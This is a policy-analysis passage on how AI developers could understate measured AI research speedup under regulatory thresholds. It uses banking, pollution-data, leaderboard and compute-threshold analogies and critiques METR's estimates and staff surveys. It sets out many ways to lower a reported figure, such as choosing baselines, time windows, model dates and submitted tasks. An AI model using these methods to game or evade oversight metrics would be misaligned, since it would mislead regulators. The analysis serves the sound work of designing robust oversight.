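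The bank's later losses provide a check on the reported value. An *exception* is a day when the loss exceeds that value. An accurate 99% figure should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. A riskier portfolio should have a higher value-at-risk but no more exceptions. If a bank reported only 80% of its true value-at-risk, and its losses followed a normal distribution, it would have about eight exceptions a year.

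Regulators count each bank's exceptions over the past year. A bank with four or fewer is in the Green zone and has a capital multiplier of 3. A bank with five to nine is in the Yellow zone, where its multiplier rises and it has to show that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the Red zone, where its multiplier is 4 and it may lose permission to use its own model.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from accurate models, but the average for 2007–2009 was 1.52. The financial crisis could explain this without any understatement, because markets became more volatile than the models had allowed for. The study therefore controlled for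 conditions that affected every bank in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks.

Incentives still had an effect. A bank had 1.17 more exceptions in a quarter when its equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of that quarter. Banks with little equity find it most expensive to raise more, so they gain the most from reporting a low risk figure. Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank understated its value-at-risk by roughly 20%, which would cut its capital requirement for trading risk by a fifth.

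Being badly prepared for the crisis, for example, could also leave a bank with both low equity and a poor model. To separate bad modelling from incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks near the line between Green and Yellow. Banks expecting to stay in the Green zone have a reason to report cautiously, because a few more exceptions would bring extra scrutiny. Banks already heading for the Yellow zone face that scrutiny anyway, so they lose less by understating risk. In the narrowest comparison, the Yellow group averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter and the Green group 0.50. This supports the incentive explanation, but the entire Yellow group contains only 24 observations, and a model that failed repeatedly last year might fail again regardless of incentives.

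The link between low equity and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, so the banks' figures were least reliable when regulators most needed them. Speedup figures could have the same weakness, because a company loses most from a forced pause when research is moving fastest and its rivals are close behind.

The analogy fails because a bank's estimate is tested about 250 times a year, while a speedup figure has no comparable test. Outsiders could compare a company's next models with the rate of capability progress it reported, and might find a large error. But the speedup from AI also depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which no later event reveals. If the models are better than the reported figure implied, the company can credit a larger training run or a lucky discovery, and that explanation may be true.

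### Permitted choices inside the banks' models

Begley and colleagues could see that some figures were too low, but they could not see how the banks had calculated them. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines the banks' methods, using disclosures from 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019. Regulators let these banks choose how to simulate losses, whether to model a ten-day period directly or scale up a one-day estimate, and how many years of past data to use, with a minimum of one.

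Reported risk was about 10% higher when a bank used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios, and 13% higher when it scaled up the one-day estimate. It was about 50% higher when the bank used more than the required year of data. Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside periods of high volatility, losses did not often exceed the lower figures, so the check against later losses would usually have missed them. A version of the paper accepted for publication, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), adds that banks with a less conservative simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less.

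This is the banking evidence closest to a speedup study, where a company also has to choose how much history to include and how to turn raw data into one number. The regulator allowed all these methods, so a bank could lower its figure substantially without making a false statement. The percentages don't carry over to AI, though, and a bank may have chosen a simple method for other reasons, such as cost.

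### Two estimates of the same risk

Banks also estimate how likely their borrowers are to default. In 2007, Germany began to let banks use these estimates to set their capital requirements. Supervisors approved one portfolio of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and some under the old ones. It reported a default probability for both, but a lower probability reduced the capital it needed only for loans under the new rules.

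*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach, while some of their loans were still under the old rules. Many companies had loans from two of these banks at once, one under the new rules and one under the old. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates for loans under the new rules, which affected capital requirements, were 22% to 29% lower.

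The banks charged average interest rates of 8.8% on loans under the new rules and 7.9% on the others, which suggests they knew the first group was riskier, even though they reported it as safer. More borrowers in the first group also defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the requirement had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, 76% more than they had to hold for these loans.

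Banks' default estimates for existing loans did not change significantly after a portfolio moved to the new rules, so the banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. The largest errors were in loans made after the reform. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the first year of the new rules fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. Some of the bias may have come from motivated reasoning instead of deliberate understatement.

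A regulator of AI companies could borrow the idea of comparing two estimates of the same quantity when only one has regulatory consequences. A company that reports a multiple of 1.8 may have used another figure to plan hiring and computing power, where a low estimate would only hurt the company. Both figures would have to use the same definition of speedup. The regulator would also have no later outcome to check the estimates against, whereas the German study had records of which borrowers defaulted.

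### Air pollution and the bunching test

For years China's cities reported their own air quality. The central government graded local officials partly on their number of "blue-sky days", which were days with an air pollution index of 100 or less. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automatic monitors got the full 20 points for air quality if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days. Below 85%, an extra blue-sky day was worth only about a tenth of a point.

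Even this small reward seems to have affected the readings. TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* describes an analysis in which the environmental consultant Steven Andrews found that Chengdu had 52 days just under the cutoff in 2007 and none just over it. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* reports a significant jump in the index figures of 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained ten years of confidential daily data from 113 cities and applied a formal test for bunching. Its basic assumption is that a city can influence its pollution but can't control it exactly, because the wind and thousands of drivers also affect it. Days slightly below the cutoff should then be about as common as days slightly above it. The test estimates the height of the distribution immediately below the cutoff, $f^{-}$, and immediately above it, $f^{+}$, and calculates

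$$\theta = \ln f^{+} - \ln f^{-}.$$

If everyone reports honestly, θ should be close to zero. If readings just below the cutoff are twice as common as readings just above it, θ is about −0.69. A value too far below zero to be chance suggests that someone moved readings from above the cutoff to below it.

For PM10, the fine dust that caused most of the bad days, 61 cities had a suspicious jump, when chance alone would have produced about six. The readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide showed no such pattern, as expected, since those gases seldom decided whether a day met the standard. Irregularities were also more likely on clear days with little wind, when a good reading would have looked believable. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each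 year were manipulated.

The test can partly distinguish false readings from real improvements. If a city closes factories, its readings may cluster below the cutoff of 100, but the weather will still scatter some of them across it, so the number of readings shouldn't drop sharply right at the cutoff. However, the test can't detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a sharp drop.

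A bunching test would provide little evidence with only a handful of AI companies. Each Chinese city supplied more than 3,000 readings, while five AI companies reporting every six months for three years would supply 30 in total. Suppose six of those 30 are close to the threshold, and each is equally likely to land on either side. All six would fall below it by chance one time in 64, so that result would at least be suspicious. But at least five of the six would fall below it 11% of the time, which is too often to be good evidence of understatement. The test would be weaker still in practice, because reports from the same company aren't independent. A company whose multiple is climbing quickly might also publish only one figure near 2. With three such companies, all three figures would be below the threshold by chance one time in eight.

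Anyone with an instrument can also measure air quality. The US embassy in Beijing has published its own readings of finer dust since 2008. Outside auditors can also sample factory chimneys, as they did in an experiment in Gujarat, India. No instrument measures a research speedup, and to estimate one, an outsider needs the company's records and some agreement on the baseline.

Each reported figure may carry a stronger incentive to misreport under a speedup trigger than it did in the Chinese case. Officials there gained a tenth of a point from a single good day, while a company's right to continue its research would depend on one or two figures a year.

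### Choosing the best score on a public ranking

AI companies have already been able to pick their results on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a high rank brings publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site had let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

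Publishing only the highest score from several versions can raise the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some random error, and the highest of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations of that error above the true level. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. A company that publishes the lowest of several speedup analyses can understate its speedup in the same way. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish the results for every version and forbid companies to withdraw scores. Medical journals adopted a similar solution when they began to require researchers to register clinical trials in advance.

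Companies could also train for the ranking. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is a change in conduct because the model itself changed, but the change was aimed at the test. Under a speedup trigger, a company could neglect the model skills that the official index covers and work on those it omits.

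Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared there less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and the main complaint doesn't depend on trusting them, since anyone can work out the effect of publishing only a company's best result. The case shows that AI companies will use a selective testing system if offered one. It doesn't show that they would do the same if a regulator asked for results and penalized concealment. The incentive on the Arena was also to score high rather than low.

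### Loopholes in compute thresholds

Training compute is much easier to measure than research speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it as objective, quantifiable and verifiable after training, which helps explain why lawmakers chose it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

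There is still no agreed standard for what to count as training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The EU also counts later training and the production of artificial training data.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold:

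| Technique | How it could keep the count low |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training on selected data | The US order did not make clear whether it counted |
| Reusing a smaller or older model to train a new one | Saves up to about 90% of training compute |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | Saves 20% to 76% |
| Letting the finished model compute for longer on each answer | With 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer, needs about a hundredth of the training compute |

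If reuse gives the full tenfold saving, a model that would need 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations from scratch needs only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, half the EU threshold. The model is just as capable, and the reported number can still be accurate. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the EU threshold encourages companies to get models under it without making them less dangerous.

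They do not show that any company has used these techniques to avoid regulation. Developers have other good reasons to save computing power, so a model just below a threshold does not prove that its developer meant to avoid regulation. Legislators can also close a loophole by changing the definition. Pistillo and Villalobos propose, for instance, that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

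A speedup rule would also need to specify, for example, whether it covers research by contractors or experiments that AI agents run overnight. When regulators and a company agree on which operations to count, they can look up the total. But even if they agreed on every team and model that a speedup rule covers, they could still get very different estimates of the speedup, as METR did when it tried different analyses for Anthropic.

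## How the baseline and the time window change the figure

Suppose a company's capability index rose by 30 points over the past year. Before AI helped much with research, the index rose by 15 points a year on average, with a slow stretch at 12 and an equally long fast stretch at 18. If a rule attaches duties to a multiple of 2, the company could defend any of these figures:

| Current pace (points a year) | Baseline (points a year) | Multiple |
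|---|---|---|
| 30, over the past 12 months | 12, the slow stretch | 2.5 |
| 30, over the past 12 months | 15, the average | 2.0 |
| 30, over the past 12 months | 18, the fast stretch | 1.67 |
| 36, over the past 6 months | 15, the average | 2.4 |
| 25, over the past 18 months | 15, the average | 1.67 |

All five rows use the same data. The index rose at an annual rate of 24 points in the first half of the past year and 36 in the second half. An 18-month window adds six months at the old average pace, or 7.5 points, so the index gained 37.5 points over the window, or 25 a year. Varying both the baseline and the window widens the range further, from 1.4 (25 divided by 18) to 3.0 (36 divided by 12).

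Each baseline can be defended. The fast stretch shows what the staff could do without AI, and the average is less likely to reflect luck. The slow stretch may be fairest if a single unrepeatable idea produced the fast one. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace, which tends to give a lower multiple, but people can still disagree about how long a pace must last to count as sustained.

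A long window hides a recent speedup. If a fraction *f* of the window came before the speedup and the true multiple since then is *m*, the measured multiple is

$$f + (1-f)\,m.$$

If research ran at the old pace for a third of the window, the true multiple has to reach 2.5 before the measured one reaches 2. The measured multiple can lag even when the window includes no time at the old pace. If the pace climbs steadily, a twelve-month average equals the pace six months ago, so the measured multiple would cross the threshold six months after the actual pace does.

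Short windows avoid this delay but are noisier. If new models arrive at a steady rate, halving the window leaves half as many scores, spread over half the time, which makes the error in the fitted slope about 2.8 times as large. A company that dislikes its six-month figure may therefore well be right if it calls the figure too noisy to use.

The baseline also depends on which years it covers. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A current pace of 30 points a year would be twice the later rate but almost four times the earlier one. OpenAI's policy compares progress with 2024, the year in which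 the rate changed. The size and date of the change also vary with the measure. Epoch AI notes that progress on METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, sped up by only 40%, in October 2024.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR faced the same choices when it measured the pace at Anthropic. Its published estimate relies on AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index uses item response theory, a method that can also compare pupils who sat different exams. In its usual form, a model of capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* of

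$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all these values together, so each model needs results on only some of the benchmarks.

Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this scale before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to METR's fit as reported by Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. METR's central estimate of the ratio of the two rates is 1.9.

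The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 also comes from the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. A ratio of slopes depends on whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down, though not on where the scale starts or how large a point is. If a different assumption shrank every point above the October 2025 level by a quarter, the recent pace would fall from 29 to about 22 and the multiple from 1.9 to about 1.45, even though every model had given the same answers. METR said that most of the alternatives it tried fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which one a company should use.

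METR's overall conclusion of about 2 also drew on the redacted evidence. The figure applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Brinsa notes that most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion.

The baseline for that conclusion runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra's summary gives it as the twelve months before October 2025, but the difference matters little. In Epoch AI's public table, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 13 points a year over the last twelve months of that period.

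Dividing the period differently changes the figure a great deal. The same table implies a pace of about 17 points a year from June 2024 to February 2025, but only about 8 from February to September 2025. The public and internal scales don't match exactly, but if they did, a current pace of 29 would be 1.7 times the faster pace and 3.6 times the slower one. Bot Mutiny reports that METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

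Loose wording can also change the baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Taken literally, that makes the baseline November 2025, when the pace on METR's fit had already risen to 29 points a year, so the multiple would be 1. A rule that said "twice the pace of a year ago" would have the same defect, because a company that permanently doubled its pace once could stay under the threshold every year afterward.

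### Anthropic's models or everyone's

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Globaia summarises METR's two possible explanations for the gap. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, part of its later rise was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, the old scores overstated what those models could do. Progress since then would look slower than it was, and 1.4 would be too low.

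A rough calculation from public scores produces a similar gap. The top score among Anthropic's models rose about 25 points a year between September 2025 and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the earlier rate of 12.5. The top score across all companies rose about 19 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2, only about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 15. Each rate is calculated from just two models, and both recent periods end just after a large jump. Epoch AI also refits the index as new models arrive, which can move older scores by a few points. Still, the public data make the catching-up explanation hard to dismiss.

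In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now covers METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up because it benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train reasoning models this way. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the second doubling, one might expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice, but each company has had only one doubling.

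This is a serious alternative, but the timing doesn't fit it well. Epoch AI's table includes a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, about eight months before Anthropic's pace changed. The argument therefore holds only if Anthropic had the method for most of a year before using it at a scale that made much difference. That is possible, but outsiders can't settle it without internal data on reinforcement learning.

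A rule could reasonably compare a company's research speed with its own past or with the industry's. The company's own past is the natural baseline for measuring whether its research has sped up. To judge whether AI has pushed research beyond what was already possible, the industry's past is better, because a company that copies its rivals' methods will also speed up relative to its own past.

### Unreleased models and their dates

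METR's estimate was higher than the roughly 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of these newer models stayed on the steeper trend seen with Anthropic's Mythos model. With public models alone, one could much more easily argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate.

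A one-time jump can look like a faster pace for a while. Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year, and one year it also jumps by 10 points. It gains 25 points that year, or 1.67 times its usual pace. Over two years that include the jump, it gains 40 points, or 1.33 times its usual pace. A company that reports the higher multiple after the first year has made no error, but its research may not have sped up.

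The unreleased models don't rule out a combination of a one-time jump and a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with different sets of models and trend lines. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. Epoch AI found that an earlier change, the introduction of reasoning models, brought both a one-time improvement and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

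The difference matters to a regulator because after a one-time jump the company returns to its old pace, and a duty meant to restrain accelerating research would come too late to do much. If the slope has changed, progress continues at the faster pace. But several months may pass before there are enough new models to tell the two apart, and until then a company that wants to stay below a threshold can sincerely argue that the change was a one-time jump.

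The slope also depends on which date an analyst assigns to each model. METR used the day on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Release dates would give the same slope if every model waited equally long before release, since every point would shift by the same amount, but unequal waits would distort it. Suppose two models differ by 30 points and became available internally a year apart. If the company released the older one after a month and the newer one after four, their release dates are 15 months apart, and the pace drops from 30 to 24 points a year. Against a baseline of 15 points a year, the multiple falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

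The company could lower a figure based on public release dates by holding back its newest model while its own researchers kept using it. Using internal release dates prevents this, but the company controls those too. It could give a new model to a few hundred researchers and delay wider internal access, so that the model sped up research for weeks before its recorded release date.

A company also has some freedom to choose which version of a model to count. METR's chart includes an early version of one unreleased model, and dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones. The internal models scored about 1.6 or 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts, or three weeks' progress at the recent pace. This gap hardly matters over several years, but it could matter in a six-month window if the company measured a weaker version at the end than at the start.

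### How much of the faster pace is due to AI

Anthropic could have sped up because it hired more people, bought more computing power or had better ideas. METR interviewed staff and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

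METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of today's faster pace, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't reconstruct the figure. In the interviews Brinsa describes, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

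Estimates of AI's share might differ even with perfect data, because hiring and AI multiply each other's effects. Suppose a company doubles its staff and AI doubles what each person gets done, so that total research work rises from 1 to 4. Without either the hiring or the AI, the total would be 2, so each seems to account for two of the three extra units. But adding AI to the original staff would have produced only one extra unit. The company can therefore defend an AI share of one third, two thirds, or one half if it splits the overlap evenly, and it would probably prefer one third if its duties depended on the answer. The overlap is likely to be large, because METR found that AI at Anthropic mostly helps human researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

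The next table shows the speedup due to AI alone under several assumptions. It uses the multiplicative method, which raises the overall multiple to the power of AI's share.

| Overall multiple | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

If the trigger were a twofold speedup from AI alone, only the two highest values in the bottom row would lead to duties. For AI's contribution to reach 2, the overall multiple has to reach about 2.4 when AI's share is 80%, and 4 when its share is 50%.

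METR's 80% is AI's share of the acceleration in October 2026, whereas the AECI slope covers the whole year since October 2025, when AI's share was probably lower at first. If the share averaged 60% over the year, AI's contribution to a multiple of 1.9 would have averaged about 1.5. A company could therefore report 1.5 for the year or 1.7 for the present, based on the same view of what happened.

### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

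OpenAI's data on *pretraining loss* produce a far larger multiple than anything METR found at Anthropic. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published this measure, as log-perplexity, for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, using a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out one unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

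This concerns a different company and a different quantity, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 1.9 for Anthropic. It also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall.

Much of the multiple comes from a very slow baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The change in slope coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, some of the recent gains came from work done during those two years. If the fall in loss is spread over the two years before February 2026 as well as the nine months after it, the rate is about 0.06 a year,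 which is 2.7 times the old pace instead of 7.1.

The measurement could exaggerate the change. With GPT-4o, OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model predicts. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per piece could stay flat while the models improved. That would make the baseline look slower than it was. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for the switch. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the pattern but doesn't rule it out.

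Capability scores for the same period show no comparable change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on the discrepancy. OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, the MCI, does. The MCI appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. OpenAI could thus report a multiple of 7 on one reputable scale and about 1 on another.

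Loss can also fail to reflect progress at all. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. That 22-point gap is almost a year and a half of progress at the frontier's pace since April 2024. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't change the pretraining loss.

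Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica reports one of them, that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A trigger based on loss would create the same incentive. A company could keep its reported multiple near 1 by not improving its pretraining, even if its models improved as much as o3 did over GPT-4o.

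## How the choice of tasks, staff and survey questions changes the figure

A company can avoid disputes over capability scales by measuring labour uplift, or how much AI speeds up its staff's work, instead of model capability. This requires no capability index or record of earlier models. But the company has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

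Researchers usually get that estimate from a controlled task study or a staff survey. In a controlled study, they allow AI on some tasks, forbid it on others and compare the times. In a survey, they ask staff how much AI helps them. This is quick and cheap, but respondents have to imagine doing their present job without AI, which they are not very good at.

### The 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, so they overestimated its effect by roughly 40 percentage points.

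The developers' mistaken estimates matter more here than the slowdown, which is out of date because they were using early-2025 tools. They had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong. But that doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every later survey. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which would hardly apply to staff at Anthropic.

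### Why the follow-up probably came out too low

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The labour uplift was therefore about 1.2 for the returning developers and 1.04 for the new ones, but both intervals include no effect.

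METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than it measured, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

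A few tasks of that kind can change the figure a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, an uplift of 3.0. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the study, the uplift drops to 1.1. With all ten included, the analyst could instead report the geometric mean of the speedups on each task, which counts a short task as much as a long one and gives 1.7.

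Other problems also made the measured speedup too low. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon tasks that are slow to do by hand, the tasks that remain make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to log their time when they ran several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task appears to have spent three hours.

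METR called its data very weak evidence for the size of any increase since early 2025. Its summary for general readers, *Progress Report* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. Both descriptions are fair, but a company that had to say whether it had reached a regulatory threshold would have a reason to prefer the first.

This matters for a trigger because randomised trials have a better reputation than surveys. A company that wanted a low labour uplift could copy METR's design, let its engineers choose which tasks to submit, and report a figure close to 1. It would have followed a respected method and reported the result accurately. The company could avoid some of the problem by requiring everyone to take part, but other design choices can also change the result. If it gives everyone a fixed list of tasks, for instance, whoever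 writes the list has a lot of control over the measured uplift.

### Work that nobody would do without AI

AI also changes which tasks people take on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how many times more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership ranged from 1.4 to 2 across three questions.

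METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. The work takes four hours, a tenth of the working week, and would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work, the academic has done 156 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, for an uplift of 3.9. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and on the tasks that would have filled the week anyway, the uplift is 1. If the website turns out to be useless, the academic has lost four hours.

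A company could defend counting all the work done with AI or only the work that people would have done anyway. For the narrower count, it could tell a regulator that dashboards and websites don't bring the next model any closer, which is true of many dashboards. But that count would also leave out experiments that researchers used to skip because they took too long to set up, and those may be how AI speeds up research. Anthropic reports that its Claude model made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes would add nothing to a narrow count and four years of labour to a broad one.

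In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 research staff only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with the Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower and warned that many respondents might not have thought carefully about the poll's definition of uplift. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys tend to count all their current tasks, including those they took on because AI made them easy.

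It is also unclear what a fourfold uplift would mean for the company as a whole. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, offers one interpretation, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them in exchange for technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. An employee who says "about four times" has probably not considered that trade.

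### Who answers

The result also depends heavily on whom the company asks. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults who use AI at work. For tasks that suit AI well, 59% of the staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the other group. Anthropic's staff have different jobs and more practice with the tools, so both groups' answers could be accurate.

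Differences within one organisation can be just as large. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use an AI agent, so they leave out the parts of the job where AI was no help.

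In METR's survey of 349 people, its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates to allow for overconfidence. They may, however, have lowered them too far, or may do work that AI helps with less. If METR's explanation is right, a company could get a lower figure by telling its staff about the trial before they answered, which many survey designers would consider good practice.

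METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people doing the work. Following this advice would be reasonable, but it would probably also lower the reported uplift. If a company changed its survey this way just before a threshold took effect, a regulator would have a hard time telling whether the company was trying to measure uplift better or to understate it.

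### The survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

In its *Risk Report* for February 2026, Anthropic used a small staff survey to judge whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model was close to automating AI research. Its automated tests could no longer settle the question. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set, and it scored 0.613 on another. Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher only if the score was below 0.6.

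The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work as an agent, could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The threshold was a probability above 50%. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

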